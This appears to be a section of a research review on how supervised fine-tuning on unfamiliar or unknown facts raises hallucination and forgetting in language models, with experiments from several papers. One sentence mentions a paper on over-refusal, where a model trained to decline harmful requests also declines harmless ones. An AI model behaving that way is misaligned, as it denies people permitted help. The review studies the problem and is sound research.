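Competition between complete replies cannot explain the fall either. A log-probability of −90 corresponds to a probability of about $10^{-39}$, so even after its probability rose, a typical trained reply took almost none from the others. Tokens compete directly only when they could follow the same text, and an unrelated reply shares little more than the prompt with the trained one. More likely, training on fluent replies lowers the logits of out-of-place words in many contexts, which would also be spillover through the kernel, but downward.

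### Whether the prompt matters

The gap between the mismatched answer and the test-set reply shows that training on an answer raises its probability after a prompt where it does not belong. How much this increase depends on the prompt remains unclear, because the model may have learned the text of the reply and now assign it a higher probability after any prompt.

To separate these possibilities, an experimenter would score trained answers after prompts that the model has never seen. Ren and Sutherland took a second set of measurements with unseen prompts, but the replies were also new to the model. Compared with the first set, the curves differed most for the prompt's own reply, next for the mismatched answer and less for the rephrasings, an order that fits their account. But because the prompt and the reply changed together, the comparison cannot separate the effect of training on one from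 that of training on the other. It also leaves out the case that matters most in practice, where a user asks a new question and the model replies with an answer from its training data.

According to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, the mismatched answer should gain more probability when the two prompts are about similar topics, and similarity between prompts plays a significant role in hallucination. The kernel makes this plausible, but the experiment did not compare similar pairs of prompts with dissimilar ones. The paper describes the mismatched answers as replies to unrelated questions, and they still gained probability on average. Some spillover therefore does not seem to require similar topics, and how much similarity adds remains open.

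*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* offers a rival explanation in which the particular question matters less, because the model learns what kind of response unfamiliar questions receive in general. If an answer becomes more probable after unrelated prompts, that would also fit this explanation, at least in part.

### From a higher log-probability to a false answer

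Like Ren's thesis, the abstract of *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* presents the link to hallucination only as a hypothesis. The body of the paper makes a stronger claim, based on the rising curve, that the model might reuse answers, but several steps are missing between the curve and that conclusion.

A gain of 40 units, like that of the prompts' own replies, multiplies a reply's probability by about $2 \times 10^{17}$, but the complete reply remains extremely improbable. The mismatched answer gained less, so a model would almost never reproduce a long irrelevant reply word for word by chance. If answer reuse happens in models like these, it is more likely to involve a phrase, a name or a short answer, but a total over the whole reply cannot show which parts became more probable.

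The total also combines the probability of starting an answer with the probability of continuing it. As with "Marta Lindqvist", a higher chance of continuing an answer matters only if the model starts it. Suppose a mismatched answer has ten tokens, and training halves the probability of the first token but doubles the probability of each of the other nine. The complete answer becomes 256 times as probable, although the model is only half as likely to start it. Reporting the probabilities of the first few tokens separately would show whether something like this happened.

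On the training prompts, the probability of the prompt's own reply also rose faster than that of the mismatched answer, so the odds between them shifted in favour of the right reply. Ren suggests in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* that the curves help to explain why prolonged SFT can make hallucination worse. That may be true for new questions, which have no trained reply of their own to compete, but it does not follow from the curves for the questions in this experiment. The mismatched answer did become more likely relative to the model's original reply, whose probability fell.

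The trained answers were preferred chat replies rather than facts as such, and many of them are not simply true or false. The preferred reply in the cigarette example is a request for more information, which would suit many other conversations. If such a reply becomes more probable after another prompt, the model may have learned something useful. The researchers also did not sort the answers by whether the model already knew their content, so the results don't show whether unknown facts spread further than known ones. By comparison, Kaplan and colleagues tested the model 20 times on each question to classify what it knew.

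The mean over 500 prompts could rise because most mismatched answers gained a little or because a few gained a lot. Long replies also affect the mean more, because their totals include more tokens. Answer reuse would be a more serious problem if the gains were concentrated in a few short factual answers, but we cannot tell from the mean whether they were.

Ren and Sutherland tracked probabilities during training but did not check what the models wrote. Ghosh and colleagues partly filled this gap in their tracing study by finding borrowed phrases in replies that models had written, though they did not track the probability of those phrases during training. Together the two studies make answer reuse more believable than either does alone. A stronger test would fine-tune a model on short factual answers, sample its replies to new questions and count how often the trained answers appear where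 they are wrong.

Developers often follow SFT with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred replies relative to less preferred ones. When Ren and Sutherland ran DPO after SFT, the probability of every reply they tracked fell much faster, including that of the mismatched answers. They attribute this to a "squeezing effect", in which pushing down an already improbable reply shifts probability to the model's most likely output and away from nearly everything else. In their DPO experiments, the log-probability of the most likely tokens rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes. The fall of the mismatched answers is therefore only partly reassuring, because DPO could strengthen a borrowed phrase if SFT has already made it the model's most likely continuation.

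Other researchers have since applied the formula to different problems. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) uses it to study the squeezing effect in models that process images as well as text. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* uses it to study over-refusal, where a model trained to decline harmful requests also declines harmless ones. Over-refusal is a similar spillover, since a response trained on one set of prompts appears on others. Neither paper repeats the test with mismatched answers, so neither replicates it. Ren reports the original experiment again in a thesis and acknowledges that the evidence comes from medium-sized datasets and models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Much larger models might separate prompts more cleanly or memorise answers more quickly, which would have opposite effects on answer reuse.

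### The comparison with "type B" hallucinations

In support of the hallucination hypothesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* cites *HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025), which collected about 150,000 responses from 14 language models that people already use and traced some of the false statements to pre-training data. *HALoGEN* classifies an error as type A if the data contained the correct fact, type B if the data contained the incorrect fact or a fact that the model took out of context, and type C if the data contained neither the correct fact nor the incorrect one.

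Type B errors include both repeating a false claim learned from a website and taking a statement from one setting and using it wrongly in another. Only the second resembles the answer reuse that Ren and Sutherland describe, so a count of type B errors cannot show how often that kind occurs.

Ren illustrates type B with a request for Python code that uses the scikit-learn library to calculate an F1 score, a measure of a classifier's accuracy. The model's code imports a function called `fscore` from the library's metrics module, which has no such function. Ren suggests that the name may have come from a tutorial or forum post that used "fscore" informally.

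This is possible, but the model could also have arrived at `fscore` by blending or shortening the names of two real functions in the same module, `f1_score` and `precision_recall_fscore_support`. Nobody can tell which happened without tracing the model's training. In either case, the example concerns the model's pre-training data and is not evidence that fine-tuning on a different question produced the error.

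The main coding evidence in *HALoGEN* concerns the names of whole packages, not functions within them. Ravichander and colleagues asked models to solve programming problems from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow and checked every package the models imported against the official Python index. They then searched pre-training text for the names missing from the index and found 28 of the 73 from the model OLMo (38%) and 21 of the 29 from Llama-3-70B (72%). Of the eight models in this analysis, only OLMo had published training data. For the others, the researchers searched public collections that the developers may have used.

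The researchers read some of the matching documents and found several ways a real name could become a wrong import. Some names belonged to files inside a single project, some to functions within other packages, and some to programs in other languages. In other cases, the package was real but the index listed it under a different name. For example, `rest_framework`, one of the supposed inventions, is the correct import name for a package listed as `djangorestframework`. The share of names found in the data therefore overstates how often a model misused something it had read.

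The pattern also varied by subject. When models wrongly described meetings between historical figures whose lifetimes did not overlap, the two names rarely appeared in the same document, so type B errors were uncommon. When models gave the wrong university for a US senator, the Llama models' likely training data often contained the right one, so many of these errors were type A. Reuse of text from the wrong context may explain some invented package names, but it does not seem to explain hallucination in general.

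Pre-training and SFT minimise the same kind of loss, so the one-step formula applies to both. Text from one pre-training document could therefore, in principle, turn up in the answer to an unrelated question, as a fine-tuned answer does. But finding a phrase from a wrong answer in the training data does not show that the data caused the error. Ravichander and colleagues call for causal studies of how including particular data affects particular hallucinations. For SFT, such a study would take fairly little compute. Researchers could train the same model twice, with and without a given answer, and compare how often that answer turns up after other questions.

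## Training on unknown facts and later errors on known ones

Ren and Sutherland's experiment left open whether training on unknown answers does more damage than training on known ones. Gekhman and colleagues tested this in 2024 by fine-tuning one model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts. The unknown facts did little harm until the model learned them. It then began to give wrong answers to many questions it could answer before.

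### Four degrees of knowledge

Gekhman and colleagues call their test SliCK, for Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge. They put each question to the base model after four solved examples of the same type. For example, a question about a birthplace followed four other birthplace questions with their answers. They repeated this with ten random sets of examples. For each set, they recorded one greedy answer, generated by taking the most probable token at every step, and 16 answers sampled with some randomness.

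| Category | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Share of 81,700 training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All correct | Not used | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Some correct | Not used | 25% |
| WeaklyKnown | None correct | At least one correct | 17% |
| Unknown | None correct | None correct | 34% |

The capital of Toledo District, Belize, is a MaybeKnown fact because the model's greedy answer was sometimes Punta Gorda, which is correct, and sometimes Belmopan. Scott McGrew's occupation is WeaklyKnown because the correct answer, "journalist", appeared only among the sampled answers, while the greedy answers included "film director" and "actor".

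An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly, which could underestimate the model's knowledge. The researchers read 100 rejected answers and found that 90 were wrong, while the other 10 either paraphrased the reference or differed from it in specificity. Later results also supported the Unknown label, since even after fine-tuning no model answered more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly.

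### Early and late in training

Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2-S on questions from EntityQuestions, a dataset built from the public database Wikidata. The training questions covered 12 types of question, or relations, such as where someone was born or whom they married. The researchers held back seven other relations for a separate test. Every training set had 6,142 examples and the same balance of relations. Only the share of Unknown facts varied. No test question shared its subject with a training question, so the model had to answer from what it had learned in pre-training.

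Training ran for 50 epochs (passes through the data), by which point the models reproduced every training answer. The researchers also recorded results at early stopping, the epoch with the best accuracy on a separate development set. This came after 5 to 10 epochs, when the models had learned most of the known examples but only a small fraction of the unknown ones.

With half the examples unknown, test accuracy was 43.0% at early stopping and 38.8% after 50 epochs. This drop alone does not prove that the unknown facts caused it, because long training might damage a model whatever the data, and a set with more unknown facts also has fewer known ones to learn from. So the researchers deleted the unknown examples and trained again on the smaller sets. Deleting them made almost no difference at early stopping. After 50 epochs, the models trained without unknown facts had lost very little accuracy,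 and those trained with them were clearly worse.

The one-step formula suggests that the harm comes late because an unknown answer keeps a large residual for many epochs, and so keeps changing the shared weights. This explanation fits the results of Gekhman and colleagues, but they did not measure residuals and so did not test it.

To put a number on the harm, they recorded after each epoch how many known and unknown examples each model had learned, and fitted a straight line to the test accuracy:

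$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{6142} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{6142}$$

Under the linear fit, a model that had learned a full set of known examples would gain 7.3 percentage points, and one that had learned a full set of unknown examples would lose 8.3. The fit accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy ($R^2 = 0.86$). It predicts 28.6% accuracy for a model that has learned only unknown facts, compared with an actual 25.8%, and 36.4% for the half-and-half mixture, compared with an actual 38.8%. These errors suggest that accuracy falls slowly while known examples are plentiful and faster as they disappear.

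The clearest evidence of forgetting comes from models trained on a single category. The table gives their accuracy in percent.

| Trained only on | HighlyKnown test facts, early stopping | HighlyKnown test facts, 50 epochs | All test facts, early stopping | All test facts, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 98.7 | 98.4 | 40.5 | 40.0 |
| MaybeKnown | 98.4 | 97.5 | 43.6 | 43.2 |
| WeaklyKnown | 95.0 | 73.5 | 39.2 | 35.4 |
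| Unknown | 95.6 | 55.8 | 37.5 | 25.8 |

Before fine-tuning, the model answered every HighlyKnown question correctly under all ten prompts when using greedy decoding. After 50 epochs of fine-tuning on unknown facts, it answered 44% of the HighlyKnown questions incorrectly.

Training on WeaklyKnown facts also did considerable damage, although the model had some trace of them. This makes sense if the residual matters more than whether a fact is strictly new, because the model's preferred answer to a WeaklyKnown question always differs from the target. MaybeKnown facts made the best training set overall, ahead of HighlyKnown facts. Training on them raised accuracy on MaybeKnown test facts from 60.1% to 69.9% at early stopping and barely reduced accuracy on HighlyKnown ones.

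### Other models

Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model, but the main result has held up on others. Kaplan and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, and accuracy on held-out known facts fell by about 15 points only when the training data included unknown facts. Earlier, *Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall* (2024) compared training LLaMA-7B on known, mixed and unknown facts, and found that known facts gave the best results and unknown facts the worst. *From Parameters to Prompts* (2025) reports that the gap between training on known and unknown facts widens as training goes on, and that it is smaller in models that have already been instruction-tuned.

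In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) also found an advantage to training on half-known facts. They sorted facts into five levels by how often a model completed them correctly, and fine-tuned five Llama models for one epoch. After training on 1,920 examples that it had never completed correctly, Llama-3-8B scored 83.5% on the best-known test facts, compared with 93.2% after training on the best-known facts. But training on the middle level gave the best average accuracy across all five levels, 57.5%, compared with 53.9% for the best-known facts and 45.5% for those never completed correctly.

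A model can forget facts it knew well even when its training data contains no unknown facts. Li, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Gradual Learning*, trained Qwen2-7B only on half-known (MaybeKnown) facts and then ran SliCK again. Of 34,426 facts that had been HighlyKnown, 3,192, or about 9%, had dropped below MaybeKnown. Random variation in the test cannot explain this, because no fact dropped that far when they tested the model twice without training it. The amount of forgetting depends heavily on the model. With Llama-3-8B, only 381 of 34,739 HighlyKnown facts, or about 1%, dropped below MaybeKnown after training.

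### Questions of a different type

On the seven held-back relations, the same linear fit gives a coefficient of 3.2 for known facts and −3.0 for unknown ones. Accuracy on these relations fell by up to 6 points, compared with up to 14 on the relations in the training data. Learning unknown facts about where places are can therefore cause errors about who wrote a book. Gekhman and colleagues take this as a sign that the model learned to give answers that its existing knowledge does not support. The same thing follows from Schulman's conjecture.

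But some of the held-back questions closely resembled training questions, even though the researchers had discarded five relations for being too similar. The training set asked "Where was [E] founded?", where [E] stands for a name, and the held-back set asked "Who founded [E]?" Another pair asked which country something was created in and who created it. All the questions also shared one short format. The harm could have spread through shared words and shared weights without the model learning any general habit, and a fall in accuracy would look the same either way.

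### What the wrong answers were

Gekhman and colleagues also define a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question that the model knew before. They estimate the rate from test accuracy, reasoning that questions the base model could not answer stay unanswerable and so contribute little to the differences between models. This is a sound way to measure factual forgetting, but it does not measure answer reuse, because they did not check whether the new wrong answers were copies of answers in the training data.

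A later study could detect reuse by checking whether each wrong answer appears among the trained answers, although a match would be stronger evidence for some relations than for others. There are few countries, so a wrong country will often match a trained answer by chance, while a wrong spouse rarely would.

Like Kaplan and colleagues, they also leave open whether a lost fact is gone from the weights or merely out of reach.

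### Less-known facts and attention

Ghosal and colleagues explain how training on little-known facts can lead a model to ignore the name in a question, even though its weights still store the fact that answers it. When the model has stored a training fact poorly, the name contributes little to the target answer, so training reinforces ignoring the name.

They prove this for a very small transformer with one attention layer. Attention is the part of the network that sets how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction. In their model a question has two tokens: a subject $s$, such as a person's name, and a token $p$ that stands for the type of question. Each token has a fixed vector, $\phi(s)$ or $\phi(p)$. A matrix $W_V$ stores the facts, and how well it stores the answer $a$ for subject $s$ is the fact's salience:

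$$S = \phi(a)^\top W_V\,\phi(s)$$

A second matrix, $W_{KQ}$, controls attention. A training step changes it in proportion to

$$(s_{\text{rel}} - p_{\text{rel}})\,\big(\phi(s) - \phi(p)\big)\,\phi(p)^\top$$

Here $s_{\text{rel}}$ measures how far the stored information about the subject would move the prediction towards the target, and $p_{\text{rel}}$ measures the same for the question type. If the fact is well stored, the difference $s_{\text{rel}} - p_{\text{rel}}$ is positive and attention moves to the subject. If the fact is poorly stored, the difference can be negative, in which case attention moves to the question type. Because every question of that type contains the same token $p$, the step then lowers attention to the subject in all of them, even if their subjects have little in common.

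A small example shows why poorly stored facts are lost first. Suppose attention to the subject is $\alpha$ and attention to the question type is $1-\alpha$. The subject gives the correct answer a score of 4 if the fact is well stored and 1 if it is poorly stored, while the question type gives a generic wrong answer a score of 2. With these scores weighted by attention, the model answers correctly about the well-stored fact if $4\alpha > 2(1-\alpha)$, or $\alpha > 1/3$. For the poorly stored fact, it needs $\alpha > 2/3$. If training reduces $\alpha$ from 0.7 to 0.5, the model still gets the well-stored fact right but now gets the poorly stored one wrong. The correct answer is still stored, because $W_V$ has not changed.

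Ghosal and colleagues ran a simulation in which every fact appeared in pre-training and the model could recall each one in its original form. Fine-tuning on the most frequent facts still gave accuracy about 10% higher than fine-tuning on the rarest, so the choice of fine-tuning facts can hurt accuracy even when none of them are new to the model.

Their best-controlled test on a real model used questions about countries, sports and occupations from a dataset called PopQA. They kept only training questions whose answers were "USA", "soccer" or "actor", and split them into two halves by the popularity of their subjects, judged by Wikipedia page counts. For example, the more popular half included the occupation of Vanessa Angel, and the less popular half included that of Edwin Wallock, a far more obscure actor. Both halves had the same answers and the same types of question. On test questions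 with other answers, the model trained on the more popular half scored 44.5%, and the model trained on the less popular half scored 37.4%. In Llama-7B, training on the less popular half also led to lower attention to the subject, as the theory predicts.

Both models were about equally accurate on the most popular fifth of the test questions but differed on less popular ones. Matching the training data to obscure test questions therefore lowered accuracy on them. This design also comes closer to testing answer reuse than Gekhman's does. A model that wrongly called a politician an actor would be both guessing from the question type and repeating a trained answer. The accuracy figures don't show how many errors were of this kind.

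On history questions from the multiple-choice exam MMLU, Mistral-7B scored 68.7% after training on the facts it was most confident about, 59.4% after training on the half it was least confident about, and 67.4% after training on all of them. On PopQA and EntityQuestions, training on a random half of the data worked almost as well as training on the popular half, which suggests that including some well-known facts can offset the damage from obscure ones.

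This can be consistent with the finding that MaybeKnown examples are best, because a popular fact is not always HighlyKnown, and half of a dataset probably contains plenty of MaybeKnown facts. In each study, the facts the model knew least were the worst ones to train on.

### When a whole type of question is new

If well-known examples offset the damage, the harm should depend on where the unknown facts appear in the training data as well as on how many there are. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, tested this with 3,000 invented people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a field of study. They first gave Qwen2.5-1.5B further pre-training on short biographies of 2,000 of these people. They used facts about half of this group as the known facts in fine-tuning and kept the other half for testing. The remaining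 1,000 people stayed unknown to the model.

The researchers trained a baseline model on known facts of all four types. In each variant, they replaced all the facts of one type with facts about unknown people. After three epochs, accuracy on known birth years fell from 54.9% to 25.2% when the birth years in training were unknown, and the other three types fell by similar amounts when they were replaced. The types that still had known examples lost at most about 3 points. On real questions from EntityQuestions, a type of data not used in fine-tuning, accuracy fell from 19.9% to between 14.3% and 17.9%.

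The researchers then replaced only some of the known examples of one question type with unknown ones, and either kept or removed the rest. When they kept the remaining known examples, accuracy fell slowly at first and then steeply as unknown facts came to dominate. The errors in Gekhman's straight-line fit suggest a similar pattern. When they removed the remaining known examples, even a small number of unknown facts severely reduced accuracy. A few hundred new facts could therefore be riskier in a category of their own than mixed with familiar ones. Part of the difference may be because removing the known examples also gave the model less practice with that type of question.

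These losses are much larger and faster than those Gekhman found. The model learned the known facts here in a short round of extra pre-training, so it may lose them more easily than facts that appeared many times in its original training. When Dang and colleagues repeated the experiment with real facts, accuracy on the affected type fell by 37% of its baseline value, compared with more than half for the invented people. The effect also occurred in larger models. With invented people, Qwen2.5-32B lost 74% of its baseline accuracy on the affected type after one epoch.

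Attention to the person's name fell along with accuracy, as Ghosal and colleagues' theory predicts. Dang and colleagues also added a penalty that kept the outputs of the attention layers close to their values before training. This greatly reduced the errors on the affected type and on the real questions, which is better evidence of a cause than a correlation. But the penalty also lowered the accuracy of a model trained only on known facts by 3.7%, so some change in attention is evidently useful.

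Their most relevant result for predicting the damage concerns wording. They built 12 tasks that need a reasoning step, such as saying whether a person's birth year is odd, and trained the model on one task at a time using unknown people. They then tested it on altered versions of the task using known people. Some versions changed the meaning but kept nearly all the words, such as asking whether the year is even. Others asked the same question in mostly different words, such as whether the year of birth, taken as an integer, belongs among the odd values.

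| Test question compared with the trained one | Share of tokens in common | Fall in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Same question form | 1.00 | 25.6% |
| Similar words, same meaning | 0.97 | 18.8% |
| Similar words, different meaning | 0.89 | 16.6% |
| Different words, same meaning | 0.62 | 6.7% |
| Different words, different meaning | 0.52 | 5.9% |

Changing the words cut the harm by well over half, while a change in meaning made little difference. Ranking the questions by similarity of meaning would have placed the reworded version near the top for expected harm, when it was actually near the bottom. This result fits the attention theory, which holds that harm spreads through the words that questions share. Shared words may also explain the errors on Gekhman's held-back relations, several of which reuse words from the training questions. However, five averages from one set of tasks do not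 show that word overlap can predict which individual questions will go wrong, and even the least similar questions lost 5.9%.

### Long answers

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) studied longer answers, which are more typical of fine-tuning data than one-line facts. They first had Llama-2 7B write two sets of training biographies, one from memory and one with retrieved documents to consult. They measured accuracy with FActScore, the percentage of separate claims in a text that a reference source supports. The biographies written with documents scored 55.4, compared with 39.1 for those written from memory. Yet the model trained on the more accurate set scored 35.7, while the model trained on the other set scored 37.9. Both models made about 13.5 correct claims per biography, but the model trained on the more accurate set made 23.7 false claims, compared with 21.8 for the other. The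 difference is small and comes from 183 test biographies, but its direction matters because more accurate training data should have helped.

They then fine-tuned Llama-2 70B on 3,200 instructions from OpenAssistant, varying the source of the target answers. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 53.1 on biographies with five examples in its prompt.

| Source of the target answers | FActScore on biographies | Correct claims | False claims | Preferred to the human-trained model |
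|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 53.1 | 15.3 | 13.5 | Not tested |
| Human volunteers | 44.7 | 21.1 | 26.8 | 50.0% by definition |
| The model itself | 48.5 | 19.6 | 20.6 | 48.1% |
| The model for factual requests, humans for the rest | 49.5 | 19.9 | 19.5 | 51.2% |

Fine-tuning on human-written targets lowered the score by 8.4 points, while fine-tuning on the model's own answers lowered it by 4.6. Some of the drop comes from length, since every fine-tuned model made more claims than the original, and a longer biography has to draw on less familiar details. The advantage of using the model's own answers also depended on the test. On a separate set of 141 knowledge-heavy requests, the human-trained model scored 54.4 and the mixed one 54.2.

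Lin and colleagues attribute the damage to unknown facts in the human answers, but they did not label individual claims as known or unknown. They also used ten answers per instruction from the model and only one from a human, so the training sets differed in variety as well as in how familiar the model was with their content. Becker and colleagues varied the share of unknown claims in rewritten answers, which more directly supports the explanation that unknown facts cause the damage. Neither study measures forgetting separately, since a false claim in a biography may be about something the model used to know or something it never knew.

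### Early stopping, filtering and their costs

Early stopping is the simplest remedy. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, it avoided nearly all the harm from unknown facts in mixed data because training ended before the model had learned most of them. It therefore doesn't help a developer who wants the model to learn those facts. It also requires a development set that measures factual accuracy, and Gekhman and colleagues warn that a model trained on many tasks may have a different best stopping point for each.

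Counting epochs is a poor substitute for measuring accuracy, because one epoch can mean quite different amounts of training. Ye and colleagues trained for only one epoch, but accuracy was already 8.9 points lower with 1,920 never-completed examples than with 240 such examples. Their batches held 8 examples, so one epoch on the 1,920 examples updated the weights 240 times. Gekhman's batches held 128 examples, and 240 updates took about five epochs.

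Filtering removes the unknown examples before training. In Gekhman's experiments, it protected accuracy over 50 epochs and lost almost no accuracy at early stopping, even though it shrank the training set. The main difficulty is finding out what the model knows. SliCK needs 170 answers per question, which came to more than 15 million for the full dataset. Another base model knows different facts, so the labels cannot be reused for it. Long answers also need to be labelled claim by claim, as Becker and colleagues did with OpenAssistant. Neither filtering nor early stopping is a way to teach the model the new facts.

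Li and colleagues tried to recover some of the discarded data. After training on MaybeKnown facts, they tested the model's knowledge again and ran a second stage of training on the facts that were now MaybeKnown, mixed with a fifth of the HighlyKnown facts to limit forgetting. Accuracy on HighlyKnown test facts rose from 85.0% to 86.9%. Overall accuracy rose only from 33.0% to 33.8%, a small gain for a method that requires classifying the whole dataset twice.

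Dang and colleagues changed the order of the data instead. Their method, KnownPatch, trains the model on unknown facts first and on a small batch of known facts at the end. When known facts made up 20% of the data, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts, and the method worked much better than training on the same examples in random order. It helped even on types of question that the known batch did not cover, so it did more than refresh particular facts. It requires far fewer verified facts than filtering does, but a developer would still have to check that the model remembers the new facts after the final stage.

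A developer can also keep the unknown questions and replace their answers with "I don't know". Gekhman and colleagues tried this on the half-and-half mixture. At early stopping, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Out of every 100 questions, it gave about 36 right answers and 22 wrong ones, compared with 43 right and 57 wrong for the model trained on the original answers. This cut wrong answers by more than half and right answers by about a sixth. After 50 epochs, the model's accuracy on the questions it answered was unchanged.

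## Unfamiliar training examples and the guesses they teach

After Gekhman and colleagues replaced the unknown answers in their training data with "I don't know", the model also declined many test questions it had never seen. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024), Katie Kang and colleagues propose that such behaviour arises because fine-tuning teaches a model a default reply for questions it cannot answer, and the unfamiliar examples in the training data determine that reply. The model learns to guess confidently if those examples have confident answers, and to decline if they have "I don't know".

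### A single guess for unfamiliar questions

When a training question is familiar, the pretrained model already links it to its answer, and fine-tuning can build on that link. An unfamiliar question has no such link, so the model is slow to learn its particular answer. But it can lower its loss on all the unfamiliar examples at once by learning which replies are common among them. The researchers call this an intelligent "blind guess" and define it as

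$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{(x_i, s_i) \in D_{\text{unf}}} L(P, s_i)$$

Here $D_{\text{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar training examples, $s_i$ is the training signal for question $x_i$ (in SFT, the target answer), and $P$ is a distribution over answers that does not depend on the question. The hypothesis is that the model learns $P_{\text{unf}}$ during fine-tuning and falls back on it when a test question is unfamiliar.

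When a model cannot answer the unfamiliar questions in SFT, it minimizes its average loss on them by giving each answer a probability equal to its share of the target answers. If a share $q_y$ of the unfamiliar examples have the target $y$, the average loss of making the same guess $P$ on all of them is $-\sum_y q_y \log P(y)$, which is smallest when $P = q$. Suppose the unfamiliar questions in a four-option test have the target B half the time and C the other half. Spreading the guess evenly over A, B, C and D gives an average loss of ln 4, or about 1.39, while splitting it evenly between B and C halves the loss to ln 2, or about 0.69.

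The definition is too strict for open questions. Taken literally, it allows only answers that appear in the training data, so a model asked who composed *The Salt Road* could answer Marta Lindqvist, who appears there, but not Henrik Aldous, who doesn't. It also predicts the same guess for every unfamiliar question, although a model asked for a birthplace will hardly ever reply with a composer. The paper describes the guess more loosely elsewhere, as the type of response that unfamiliar examples receive. This looser definition allows the answer Henrik Aldous, but it is harder to test because almost any confident answer fits it.

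A similar idea appeared earlier in research on networks without pretraining. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's predictions often move towards a constant close to the best single prediction for the whole training set. The pattern held on eight datasets of images and text, though not for adversarial inputs, which are designed to fool a network. Unusual inputs produced weaker internal signals, so the parts of the network that do not depend on the input largely determined the output. The newer hypothesis differs in that a fine-tuned language model's default prediction should come from the unfamiliar examples alone.

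### Tests on multiple-choice and trivia questions

The researchers tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B with LoRA on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. They first showed the base model a few solved examples before each question and recorded the probability it gave to the correct letter. They counted a question as unfamiliar if the correct letter's negative log-likelihood was above 0.36, which means a probability below about 70%. Half of the training examples were unfamiliar.

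They then trained one model on targets spread evenly over the four letters, and another on the same set with only the unfamiliar examples changed, so that half had the target B and half C. Both models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model approached 25% for each letter, and the second approached 50% for B and 50% for C. The researchers plotted the results separately for each correct letter, and the second model shifted towards B and C even when the correct answer was A or D.

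This result also helps distinguish the new hypothesis from the older one. Across the whole altered training set, B and C each made up 37.5% of the targets, and A and D each made up 12.5%. If the model had fallen back on the overall distribution of training targets, its predictions would have approached those figures instead of an even split between B and C.

For TriviaQA, a collection of short trivia questions, the researchers sampled 12 answers to each question from the base model and called the question unfamiliar if more than six were wrong. Of the three models they then fine-tuned, one trained on the correct answer to every question, and it gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. Another trained on "I don't know" for the unfamiliar questions, and it declined to answer more often instead.

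The third model, the important control, trained on just as many "I don't know" targets, but the researchers assigned them to questions at random. Its replies did not vary with how unfamiliar the test question was. To learn to abstain selectively, a model evidently needs refusals on the questions it cannot answer, not just many refusals. The experiments with Mistral 7B on TriviaQA gave similar results.

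"Unfamiliar" covers more here than "Unknown" does in SliCK. A question counted as unfamiliar even if the base model got it right five times out of 12, whereas SliCK classes a fact as Unknown only if the model never answered correctly. The researchers acknowledge that their hypothesis describes entirely unfamiliar questions and that partly familiar ones need a more detailed explanation.

The hypothesis also explains little of what happens once a model has memorised its unfamiliar examples. Gekhman's models eventually reproduced every unknown answer, and then a blind guess no longer lowered the training loss. When the target is "I don't know", however, the same reply fits every unfamiliar example, so the model has no individual answers to memorise and the residuals can shrink quickly. This may be why Gekhman's model trained on relabelled examples did not lose accuracy between early stopping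 and 50 epochs.

### Rewards in place of target answers

The definition of the blind guess also covers reinforcement learning, where the best guess is the reply with the highest average reward on unfamiliar questions. In the researchers' tests, a right answer scored 2 points, a wrong one scored −3, and abstaining scored −3 in one version and 0 in the other. On a four-option question, a random guess earns 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points on average, which is better than −3 but worse than 0. The hypothesis therefore predicts that the model will guess when abstaining is penalized and abstain otherwise. Both predictions held on MMLU and TriviaQA.

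Reward models, which score replies during reinforcement learning, also learned default scores for unfamiliar replies. They gave these replies high scores at test time, even false ones, if all their unfamiliar training examples were correct, and low scores if all those examples were incorrect. The researchers used this to build a cautious reward model. They started from Llama 2 7B and trained it on replies from that same base model, so that most of its unfamiliar examples had low scores. After reinforcement learning with this reward model, 64% of the claims in Llama 2 7B's biographies were true, compared with 53% for a standard reward model and 47% for SFT alone. For plot summaries, the figures were 80%, 54% and 45%.

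### Where "I don't know" labels fail

The idea of relabelling is older than the blind-guess hypothesis. *R-Tuning* (2023) describes a method for identifying which training questions a model can answer and training the model to decline the rest. The refusals carried over to other tasks, which suggests that the model had learned more than a list of topics to avoid.

But relabelling works much better on some errors than on others. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) sorted wrong answers by whether they depended on the subject of the question. They blocked information from the subject's name and measured how much the model's prediction changed. They called an error associated if the change was larger than the average change for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise. For example, saying that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city closely linked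 with him, would be an associated error, while saying that the little-known Brenda Johnston was born in Portland would be an unassociated one.

They then fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B to refuse 1,000 questions that had drawn unassociated errors and to keep its answers to 1,000 questions it got right. The model went on to refuse 82% of new questions that had drawn unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that had drawn associated errors. When it was trained on associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of other questions with associated errors. A default reply therefore seems to work for questions where the model retrieves little about the subject. It works much less well when the model associates a well-known person with a wrong answer, and Cheang and colleagues found that associated errors were most common for popular subjects.

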